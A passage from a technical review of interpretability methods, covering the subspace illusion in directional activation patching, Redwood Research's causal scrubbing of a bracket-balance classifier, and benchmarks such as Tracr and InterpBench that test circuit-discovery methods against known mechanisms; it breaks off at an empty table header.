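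They illustrate the harmful case with a circuit of three neurons that outputs class A when any of them fires. Two natural class-A states each activate the first or second neuron, and two natural class-B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B state changes the answer to A, as intended, but only by activating the third neuron, which is inactive on all four natural states. Adding the same vector to the other class-B state activates the first neuron, as a natural class-A state does. The same intervention can therefore work through a neuron the model normally uses on one input and through one it doesn't on another.

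As confirmation, the paper moves the first patched state to the nearest point between the two class-A states, and the answer returns to B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that point is the average of the two states, and the circuit assigns the average to class B. The same step would also undo the second patch, which used no hidden neuron. Projecting onto averages is a risky check because an average of natural states may not be natural.

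Some hidden effects appear only in certain contexts. With a third class added to the circuit, the first patch still produces A until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, and then it produces C. In the natural states, that value would have to exceed 1.25 for the answer to be C.

### The subspace illusion

The best-known example of an unused route comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied patches along a single direction v of length 1, which replace only the activation's projection on v:

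a_patched = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v,

where a is the component's value in the run under test and a′ its value in the other run. Such a patch can change the output only if the projection on v differs between the inputs and movement along v affects the output. The illusion arises when v gets these two properties from unrelated directions:

1. A "disconnected" direction u varies with the input, but later components ignore it.
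2. A "dormant" direction w can affect the output, but has the same value on both inputs.
3. The experimenter patches along their sum, v = (u + w)/√2. The projections on v differ because of u.
4. The patch adds this difference along v, and so along w too. The dormant direction takes a value it never has in a normal run, and the output changes.

For example, a component might equal (1, 0) on the clean input and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one. Its readout weights are 0 and 6, so it contributes nothing to Δ on either input. The rest of the network contributes +3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one.

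| Patch into the corrupted run | Component's value | Δ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| First entry | (1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Whole component | (1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +3 | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −9 | −1 |

Patching along (1, 1)/√2 recovers the whole gap, although patching the entire component recovers none of it. The patched value (0, 1) has the same length as the values the model produces by itself, so checking its length would not flag it.

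Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer for the order of the two names. That layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the layer's output. Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer strengthened the correct answer by 8%.

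By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream after the same layer removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and 127.5% without the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads ignore. Patching the whole stream vector removed 123.6%. The researchers therefore recommend looking for directions at bottlenecks such as the stream, where no earlier component at that position can bypass the patch.

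### The reply and the remaining disagreement

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their first objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that do carry the signal. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The third hidden value carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the readout ignores and patched along the remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction seemed to fail.

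This figure depends on the remainder being shorter than 1. They write that rescaling the remainder would increase the loss, but the patching formula requires length 1, and at that length the output is exactly 5 and the honest direction passes. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network. This supports the doubts about the test, but it does not support the calculation.

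Their broader and stronger argument is that natural activations vary along many directions, and training doesn't force all of that variation into directions that later layers use. A faithful representation can therefore have a disconnected part.

They also criticized the evidence from trained models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that several components usually share such a task, so a single one can matter without changing the answer. The direction shifted the average logit difference of about 3.5 by 46.7%, or roughly 1.6, which is large for one layer. A further objection is that a second experiment, on factual recall, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the John-and-Mary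 result, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements but dispute what a successful patch along a direction shows. Wu and colleagues reproduced the low score in the MLP layer and a high one, 70%, in the stream, and they expect disconnected parts to be common. In the numerical example, either the component does nothing or it contains two real signals, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects of +6 and −6 cancel. Patching along one direction separates them, which Wu and colleagues would count as a discovery about a distributed representation. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out cancellation but consider it unlikely, partly because a search found an even stronger direction after they randomized the layer's weights. This result is the best evidence on either side. If random weights also yield such a direction, finding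 one is weak evidence about what the layer learned, although it does show that an experimenter can control the answer there.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found effects of this type for learned directions in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through attention. The paper also points out that even in the 2023 study's example of success, the stream direction changed more answers (74.8%) than the whole stream vector did (54.8%), although the direction is only part of that vector.

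### Reducing divergence and detecting unused routes

Grant and colleagues tried to keep learned patches close to natural states. Their method searches for directions with a penalty on the distance between each patched vector and the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the patches' success rate.

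They also tested a version of the penalty on a small network that sorts 18-dimensional vectors into ten classes. Using it in place of the usual DAS objective cut the Earth Mover's Distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and success rates were above 99% with both objectives. Across 30 searches, directions with less divergence also transferred better to classes outside their training set. The researchers caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty can't improve an ordinary patch of a head or layer, because there is no direction to learn.

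Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether divergence reveals hidden pathways. They gave four language models extra neurons that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then switched those neurons off to see which successful patches had relied on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state identified these patches with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. The patches that relied on the extra neurons tended to be closer to natural states than those that didn't. A likely reason is that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer.

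A better test is to rerun each patch while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. Liu and Chen found that this test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

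The contrast was even clearer in a small ten-class classifier. With thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful patches, the distance measures also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones, while the range test flagged none. Nadaf's library for reward models labels a patch pernicious if the activation is far from natural ones and the effect is large. These results count against that rule, because a patch of a genuine cause can meet both conditions.

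Learned directions were particularly prone to using hidden routes. On the pronoun task, when DAS could exploit added neurons that left their normal range, those neurons supplied most of the final score difference in 81% to 100% of its successes. In unmodified models, no successful patch of the whole stream at one position depended on out-of-range neurons by the researchers' criterion. This is reassuring for ordinary patching but not conclusive, because the criterion caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range, and it doesn't cover attention, where *Whose Effect Is It?* found most of its effects.

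### Checks for a small classifier

In a small classifier, an experimenter can record every neuron on the whole dataset and compare each patched run with these records. If the neurons compute max(0, x), a useful first step is to list those that fire in the patched run but never in natural runs with the same predicted class. Rerunning the patch with these neurons held at zero shows whether the effect depends on them. The range test also covers neurons that are merely more active than usual. Both tests can miss unnatural combinations of values, so the experimenter should also check pairs that normally move together, such as o and h in the toy classifier.

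The distance a patch moves an activation needs a natural baseline for comparison. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the shift caused by each intervention with the normal variation between activations and with the shift at a neighbouring control position. The shifts at the two positions were similar in size but had very different effects on the output, so the size of the shift could not explain the difference.

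The same-class control also tests whether joining two runs has an effect of its own. A large movement in Δ under this control may come from the mismatch between the runs or from differences between the individual inputs. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses a related control to separate the effect of a correct state from that of any changed state. However, the same-class control would miss the subspace illusion. In the numerical example, two inputs of the same class have the same component value, so a patch between them changes nothing.

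Patching one direction inside a component can create a state the model never produces by itself. To check for this, the experimenter should patch the whole component first. If patching the direction recovers much more than patching the component, the rest of the component must oppose that direction, and the result needs further evidence before it supports a claim about the model's normal behaviour. The experimenter can repeat the search after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which takes little compute in a small network. They can also patch the whole residual stream at the same position, which creates no mismatch if that position is CLS and the patch comes after the last attention step.

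## Testing a full explanation: the balanced-brackets classifier

A patching score describes one component or route, but an explanation of a whole classifier consists of many claims about what each component computes and how the results combine. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, tried to test such an explanation in a single experiment. *Causal Scrubbing* introduces the organisation's method and applies it to a small transformer that classifies strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

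The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and every position can attend to every other. It reads up to 40 brackets and gives its answer at a CLS position in front of them. It classified randomly generated strings, about 26% of them balanced, with 99.99% accuracy.

### The proposed algorithm

A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it opens. One way to check this is to read from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The count must never fall below zero and must end at zero.

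The researchers proposed that the network does this with proportions. Let pᵢ be the share of opening brackets among all brackets from position i to the end. The network then applies two tests:

- The count test requires that p₁ = 0.5 and that the first bracket is an opening one.
- The running-balance test requires that pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position.

| String | p₁, p₂, … | Count test | Running-balance test |
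|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
|) | 1/3, 0, 0 | fail | pass |
|)( | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | pass | fail |
| )( | 1/2, 1 | fail | fail |

The trained network seems to check the first bracket, although this is logically unnecessary. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with a closing one, the part from position 2 onwards has more opening than closing brackets, so the string fails the running-balance test anyway.

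The explanation assigns each step to named components, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

1. At each position i, head 0.0 attends about equally to that position and all later ones, and writes pᵢ to the stream.
2. The MLP layers 0 and 1 turn these shares into pass or fail signals.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to CLS.
4. Head 2.1 collects the running-balance results from all positions and writes the outcome at CLS.

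The weights support the first step. An opening bracket makes head 0.0 write a vector u and a closing bracket makes it write a vector w, and the two point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. If attention is even, the head's output is

pᵢu + (1 − pᵢ)w = (u + w)/2 + (2pᵢ − 1)(u − w)/2.

The first term is constant and the second measures how far pᵢ is from 0.5. As in the bracket-generating models with uniform attention, the information about the brackets is in the values. When the receiving position holds an opening bracket, the head's attention hardly depends on which brackets it attends to.

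*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built two-layer transformer that recognises balanced strings in much the same way, but reads from left to right. Its first layer computes the running balance with uniform attention and marks errors, and its second layer adds up the errors. A transformer can therefore carry out the proposed algorithm, but this doesn't establish that the trained network does.

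### What the attribution plots showed

The researchers first used a form of logit attribution. They added a head's output at CLS to the remaining terms of the final vector, taken from other random strings, and averaged the resulting scores. Freezing the LayerNorm scale gave similar results.

If the explanation is right, head 2.0 should push the output toward "balanced" whenever a string passes the count test, and head 2.1 should do the same whenever it passes the running-balance test. Plotting the two heads' contributions against each other should then give four clusters. Balanced strings and strings that failed only the count test did appear where predicted.

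The other two groups did not. Head 2.0 pushed about half of the strings that failed only the running-balance test toward "unbalanced", even though these strings pass the test assigned to that head. The researchers had some early evidence that head 1.1 detects certain running-balance failures and copies them to position 1, where head 2.0 reads them.

Head 2.1 also pushed the output towards "balanced" for some strings that failed both tests. Many of the strings it missed end in an opening bracket but contain far more closing ones. The share of opening brackets at the last position is 1, which is a clear failure, but head 0.0 also gives some attention to earlier positions, and the closing brackets there obscure this failure. Head 2.0 can still reject these strings on their total count.

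The plots also revealed that the classifier checks the first bracket. Head 2.0 pushed the output toward "unbalanced" for many strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and these strings turned out to start with a closing bracket.

Attribution supported the division of labour between the heads, but showed that each head's label was only approximately right. It measures only direct effects, so it could not test the claims about how the heads get their information.

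### Swapping what should be interchangeable

An explanation implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at certain components. If head 2.1 reports only the result of the running-balance test, its output on one string that passes should do just as well as its output on any other. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps of this kind that an explanation allows, at the same time. For the simplest version of the bracket explanation, one trial has five steps:

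1. Pick a random reference string and note whether it is balanced.
2. Take the direct output of head 1.0 from a random string with the same count-test result as the reference, and that of head 2.0 from another such string.
3. Take the direct output of head 2.1 from a random string with the same running-balance result.
4. Take every other term of the final vector from an unrelated random string.
5. Compute the class probabilities from this mixture and compare them with the reference string's label.

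A more detailed explanation requires more swaps. If head 2.0 gets the test result from head 0.0 in the explanation, the algorithm may also take head 0.0's value on that route from a different string with the same result. The algorithm works backwards from the output in this way until it reaches the inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that scrubbing therefore intervenes on every connection in the network, including those treated as important in the explanation.

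The researchers measured performance by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Their score is

recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_network) / (L_shuffled − L_network).

L_network is the network's normal loss, 0.0003. L_shuffled, 4.30, is the loss after randomly reassigning the network's outputs to other strings, and it represents an explanation with no content.

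The method suits small networks, but according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), it becomes impractical for complicated explanations because each path through the network needs part of a run, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

### The scores

Redwood Research ran 2,000 trials per explanation. The row for a constant answer, added here for comparison, is calculated from the share of balanced strings.

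| Explanation tested | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal count and running balance | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, with the first bracket added to the count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Count test also traced back to head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Running balance tested position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Same, with corrected shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both traced versions combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
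| Constant answer: 26% chance of balanced | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first explanation left out the check on the first bracket, so for a balanced reference string it allowed swaps from strings such as ")(", on which heads 1.0 and 2.0 signal "unbalanced". Adding the check ruled out these swaps and cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The first explanation had still scored 88%, and the researchers acknowledged that this score alone would not have revealed the mistake, because the wrong feature is so highly correlated with the right one.

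The third row adds the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on the first bracket and on the share computed by head 0.0 at position 1. Under this claim, the experimenter can swap everything in head 0.0's output except the part that the formula above predicts from p₁. This changed the loss very little compared with swapping the whole output, which supports the claim that the predicted part is what matters.

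The evidence that head 0.0 matters on this route is weaker. Replacing its output there with its output on a completely random string lowered recovery by only four points, to 84%. One likely reason is that the two tests overlap. Every string with too many opening brackets fails both, so head 2.1 can still reject it without the count test.

Testing head 2.1 position by position was especially demanding. The test replaced each position's input with one from a separate string that had the same pass or fail result at that position, so a trial could involve 40 independent swaps. Head 2.1 detects a failure at any position, so a single misleading value can change the answer. If each swap had a 2% chance of introducing a false alarm, 40 swaps would introduce at least one in 55% of trials. The scrubbed network did become strongly biased towards "unbalanced", with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings,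 which accounts for nearly all of the average loss of 0.97.

The researchers improved the score by correcting pᵢ for the attention that head 0.0 gives to earlier positions. If b is the total weight on those positions, the corrected share is

b × p_before + (1 − b) × p_after,

where p_before is the share of opening brackets before position i and p_after is the original pᵢ. The algorithm still classifies every string correctly. In a string with equal numbers of both brackets, p_before and p_after lie on opposite sides of 0.5 or both equal it. Since b is always smaller than the fraction of the string before i, the corrected share exceeds 0.5 exactly when p_after does. This change fits the attribution plots too, where the corrected shares matched head 2.1's contributions more closely than the original ones.

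The combined explanation mixed values from up to 51 strings in a single trial. Its loss was 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the losses for its two parts (0.53 and 0.68), so the errors accumulated as the explanation became more complete.

### Worse than a constant answer

A model that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.57 nats.

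A constant answer, which ignores the input, has less than half the loss of the combined explanation and would score 87% on Redwood Research's scale. The scores of 72% and 84% are therefore worse than a constant answer's, and the first explanation's 88% is barely better.

High scores are easy to get on this scale because its zero point is so low. The network is almost certain of every answer, so shuffling its outputs produces confident mistakes. About 39% of the shuffled answers are wrong and the average loss is 4.30, so each wrong answer has a loss of roughly 11 nats.

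The team accepted that it should have included the constant answer in its comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful. Swapping preserves the confidence of the network's outputs even when it makes them wrong, and these confident errors raise the loss. A constant model avoids this penalty by always giving a less confident answer. The team expected rescaling the scrubbed outputs to suitable confidence levels to bring the loss well below the constant model's, but did not report trying this.

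The published accuracy supports a modest version of that claim. The combined explanation gives the right class in 82% of trials, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Assigning each of its answers a confidence of 82% would give a loss of 0.47, which is better than 0.57. So the swaps preserved some information about the reference string. But the network normally makes one error in 10,000, and it made 18 in 100 after swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is right, so the explanation is missing a lot.

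The claim about what the three heads contribute directly to the answer (second row of scores) is the best supported. Its loss of 0.30 is about half that of the constant model. The claims about how head 2.1 computes its result have much weaker support.

### Higher scores for the wrong reasons

In one test, making the explanation more specific raised its score from 77% to 84%. The score would normally fall, because a more specific explanation allows more swaps. For this test, the researchers split the input of head 2.1 at each position into the outputs of attention layer 0, MLP 0 and MLP 1, and took each output from a different string with the same result at that position. They took the remaining terms from random strings.

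The researchers did not accept this as an improvement. Some strings pass the test at a position but still carry a faint sign of imbalance there, spread over several terms. Taking each term from a different string breaks up that signal, so head 2.1 produces fewer false positives. But an explanation that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same one, which gives the original 77%. They suggested adding an adversary who chooses the most damaging swaps an explanation permits.

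In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues showed another way for false explanations to pass. They applied the method to small programs whose workings they knew. One program received two bits and was supposed to detect whether they differed, but it always returned the first bit, so it was right half the time. The false explanation was that it returned the second bit. Scrubbing turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, so the average error stayed the same and the false explanation recovered 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs.

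This kind of cancellation only happens when a model makes mistakes, so it cannot have raised the bracket scores noticeably. The method also did well in another of their tests, which compared 24 explanations of a program that adds four digits. Each explanation had a different order of addition, and the loss was higher for those further from the truth.

Scrubbing cannot distinguish two calculations that sort the inputs in the same way. For example, the conditions "a share of at most 0.5" and "a right-to-left count of at least zero" are equivalent at every position, so they allow the same swaps. Evidence that the network uses shares has to come from analyzing head 0.0 and swapping only part of its output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a similar pair of explanations that both pass scrubbing perfectly. The paper's stricter test can distinguish them if it allows only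 linear translations between the network's values and those in the explanation.

The choice of test strings matters for the same reason. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies bracket classifiers whose training data fit two rules equally well, one that checks nesting and one that only compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. On those data, both rules would permit the same swaps at the output. Telling them apart requires strings such as "())(", which Redwood Research's random test set contained.

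### Later judgments of the method

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote a few months after publication that he no longer knew how to interpret the scores. In a later review he still called the measure the most reasonable one available, but said the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which had helped persuade the team to leave the field. Lawrence Chan, another developer, replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy models, and that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic had passed his own scrubbing tests.

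Causal scrubbing has remained a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, even though the researchers trained the models to be easy to interpret. They used mean ablation instead because even one of scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit.

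*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into small parts and identifies which ones matter for each input. The rest should be removable in any combination and to any degree. Training tests this with random removals and, like the adversary Redwood Research proposed, with removals chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage. This prevents an explanation from benefiting from a lucky choice of swaps, as the one for head 2.1 did when its score rose to 84%.

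## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Redwood Research could show that its explanation of the bracket classifier was incomplete, but had no correct explanation to compare it with. Every patching study of an ordinary trained network has this problem. If patching picks out five heads, researchers have no known mechanism to check them against.

The published circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small was found by patching and ablation, although researchers often treat it as an answer key. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched each head with values from other sentences and found that some heads outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The original analysis also set aside the first MLP layer, although patching that layer made the model answer wrongly 99.9% of the time. A more reliable answer key requires a network built to follow a known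 mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable, and omits LayerNorm.

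Their main example calculates, at every position, the share of symbols so far that are "x". This takes one MLP layer followed by one attention head. Because the architecture always starts with attention and ends with an MLP layer, the compiled network also has an idle attention layer at the start and an idle MLP layer at the end.

Adding one line of code turns this into a classifier. The last MLP layer tests whether the share exceeds one half, and the result at the last position is the class. The table compares a clean input, "xaxx", with a corrupted one, "xaxa".

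| Component | Operation | Clean output | Corrupted output | Recovery when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP 1 | Marks each x with a 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | Averages the marks so far | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 1 |
| MLP 2 | Tests for a share above 1/2 | Yes at the last position | No at the last position | 1 |

Any method that finds an effect for Attention 1 is wrong. Logit attribution should credit only MLP 2, since the readout uses nothing else. Patching MLP 1 one position at a time should have an effect only at the fourth position, where the inputs differ, but setting the first mark to zero on the clean input lowers the final share from 3/4 to 1/2 and flips the class. The correct result therefore depends on the kind of test, even when the program is known.

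### Training a network to follow the program

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it apparently switched to another way of encoding each number's target position, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

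InterpBench, the collection that Gupta and colleagues built, instead trains new networks with three requirements:

1. The network must give the right answers on normal inputs.
2. Patching a component assigned to a step of the program must change the output in the same way as patching that step in the compiled network.
3. Patching a component with no assigned step must leave the answer unchanged.

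An earlier training method did not impose the third requirement, and components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified John-and-Mary circuit. One program labels words as rare, common or frequent, and another detects spam by keywords. The 16 main networks have up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no role in the intended circuit.

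One of these networks calculates the share of "x" described above. Patching any component of its circuit always changed the output noticeably, while patching any other component did so in at most 9% of cases. Zero ablation was less reliable, changing the output in 43% of cases for one component outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such results may mean the circuits are not entirely accurate, but point out that many researchers already distrust zero ablation. Both explanations could be right. The training defines the circuit by the effects of patching, so testing against that circuit favours methods that use the same kind of patch.

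### How well the methods recover known circuits

Four methods appear in most of the comparisons. All of them look for the connections between components that a task needs:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and permanently removes those with little effect.
- EAP applies gradient-based attribution patching to connections.
- EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the two inputs or their internal values.
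- Edge-SP learns by gradient descent which connections to keep.

In the newest evaluation, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each method 30 times on ten InterpBench networks and made every circuit the same size as the known one. Then they replaced everything outside each circuit with values from other inputs and measured how often the circuit still gave the whole network's answer on new inputs. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the ten networks.

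| Circuit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit | 97.3% | 100% |
| EAP-IG | 99.7% | 100% |
| ACDC | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Edge-SP | 93.9% | 100% |
| EAP | 25.8% | 99.7% |

EAP failed badly on two networks, while the other methods did well on all ten. However, a circuit can reproduce the answers without matching the known circuit. EAP-IG's average was higher than the known circuit's score on nine of the ten networks, so for each of those nine, at least some of its circuits must have contained different connections from the known one. These differences may be fairly harmless, because the known circuits here include every outgoing connection of each selected component, which for one network makes 587 connections instead of the 30 that the benchmark lists.

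Geng and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness, the usual score for choosing between circuits, can be trusted. It measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match those of the whole network. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. With replacement values from other inputs, the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer answers than the other in 2.5% of pairs for EAP-IG and up to 16.2% for Edge-SP. On average, the circuit chosen by score was worse by no more than 0.34 percentage points, so these mistakes matter little.

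Zero ablation led to much worse choices. On one network, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with versions in which they had swapped some of the connections. The score ranked the altered version above the known circuit in 71.7% of these comparisons, and in those cases the altered version reproduced, on average, 61 percentage points fewer answers than the known circuit.

According to the paper, the errors occur because replacing values outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. Restoring the normal values of some excluded connections corrected 96 of 100 selected errors, and the corrections held on new inputs. This supports the explanation, but each search could try up to 50 combinations, which makes a correction easier to find.

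Other studies measured overlap with the known circuit directly, using AUC, the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a separate neural network on the known circuits of 25 transformers and used it to score the connections of 16 others. The median AUC was 0.946. A second method, which learns which connections preserve each transformer's output, reached 0.950. Both were competitive with the four methods above. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers with known circuits, since they know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

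The original InterpBench comparison, by Gupta and colleagues, used the 16 main networks. ACDC clearly outperformed EAP. Its AUC on a randomly chosen network would be higher than EAP's on another about 91% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the trained networks were very small, which may explain EAP's poor results. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG (p = 0.10). They conclude that these two methods are equally good on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks cannot establish that.

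### Larger models with a weaker answer key

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues (2025) includes one network with a known circuit, which they trained on the John-and-Mary task using the InterpBench method. Surprisingly, exact patching of single connections did worst.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG (between internal values) | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 |

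Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching performed poorly because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also point out that the method tests each connection separately and may therefore mispredict the effect of removing many together. EAP also scores connections separately, so this can't fully explain the result. An AUC of 0.28 means the ranking tended to put the wrong connections first, which a small sample alone would not usually cause. With only one network, it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in exact patching, this network or the details of the test.

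The other four models in MIB are ordinary language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, far larger than the InterpBench networks. Nobody knows their circuits, so the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce a model's logit difference when patches replace everything outside the circuit. On its distance scale, where 0 is best, exact patching scored 0.02 on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In a model with 500 million parameters, exact patching scored 0.49, while the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.03 and 0.01.

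This is a weaker standard than a known circuit, because a circuit can reproduce the output without being the mechanism. When Geng and colleagues repeated their comparison on four tasks in ordinary language models, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Human-made circuits are also not a dependable substitute for a known circuit. The published circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced only 34% of the model's answers in their test, and three of the four search methods did slightly better on average.

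### Components that hardly interact

Even a perfect score on compiled networks would not show that a method can handle interaction, a major difficulty that arises when a component's noising and denoising effects differ. In June 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this difference in all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 programs, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

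Tracr separates variables, so patching a component affects only the operations that use its variable. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs. In the classifier for the share of "x", MLP 2 uses only the output of Attention 2, so noising and denoising that head have the same effect despite the threshold.

In a program that tests whether a string has more x's than y's, noising a head can have a full effect on the answer while denoising it has none. Suppose one head computes the share of x's, another computes the share of y's, and an MLP layer compares them. The clean input "xaxy" has shares of 2/4 and 1/4, so the answer is yes. The corrupted input "yaxy" has shares of 1/4 and 2/4, so the answer is no. Denoising the first head gives shares of 2/4 and 2/4, so the answer stays no. Noising it gives 1/4 and 1/4, which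 changes the answer from yes to no.

Components of trained models can interact strongly, as the name-copying heads of GPT-2 do. A method that scores every component separately could recover the circuits of those 99 programs without having to handle such interactions. Success on them would be little evidence that the method works on a trained classifier with backups, suppressors or thresholds that several components share.

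The count covers only the compiled networks, and the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained from them may have more interaction. In one of their trained classifiers, replacing any single component outside the circuit with its average value had no measurable effect on the answers, but replacing all of these components together lowered accuracy to 64%. The components may back each other up, or each may shift the scores slightly, and these shifts could add up to a wrong answer without any interaction. When training later networks, Gupta and colleagues patched many outside components at once to discourage backups.

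### Why an easy test is still useful

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench on similar grounds, arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large language model. They call this a worst-case analysis, but the conditions are unusually favourable, so "best case" would be a better description.

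The argument holds if the failure comes from the method and not from a peculiarity of the test network. EAP's trouble with small gradients may be a borderline case. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gradients were small only because training continued until the networks met every requirement perfectly. Lindner and colleagues likewise warn that a method might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack.

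Programming errors are easier to spot in a network whose program is known. In a layer with one working head and one idle head, a misplaced hook that affects all heads at once, like the one Huang found, could make the idle head appear to change the answer. The error would be obvious because the idle head is known to have no effect.

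## Comparisons across many models trained on the same task

Training many copies of a network on the same task shows whether a finding recurs across training runs or is specific to one. For example, attention favoured primes in all 50 of Konda's elliptic-curve networks. Comparing the copies also shows whether networks with a certain internal feature behave differently from networks without it.

### Bracket classifiers that learned different rules

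Li and colleagues trained their 270 bracket classifiers to find out whether attention patterns can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They chose training strings of which half were balanced and the rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify them equally well by comparing the totals (the counting rule) or by also checking that no bracket closes before it opens (the nesting rule). The test set contained 1,000 strings with equal totals but brackets in the wrong order, on which the two rules disagree.

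| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First bracket only |
|---|---|---|---|
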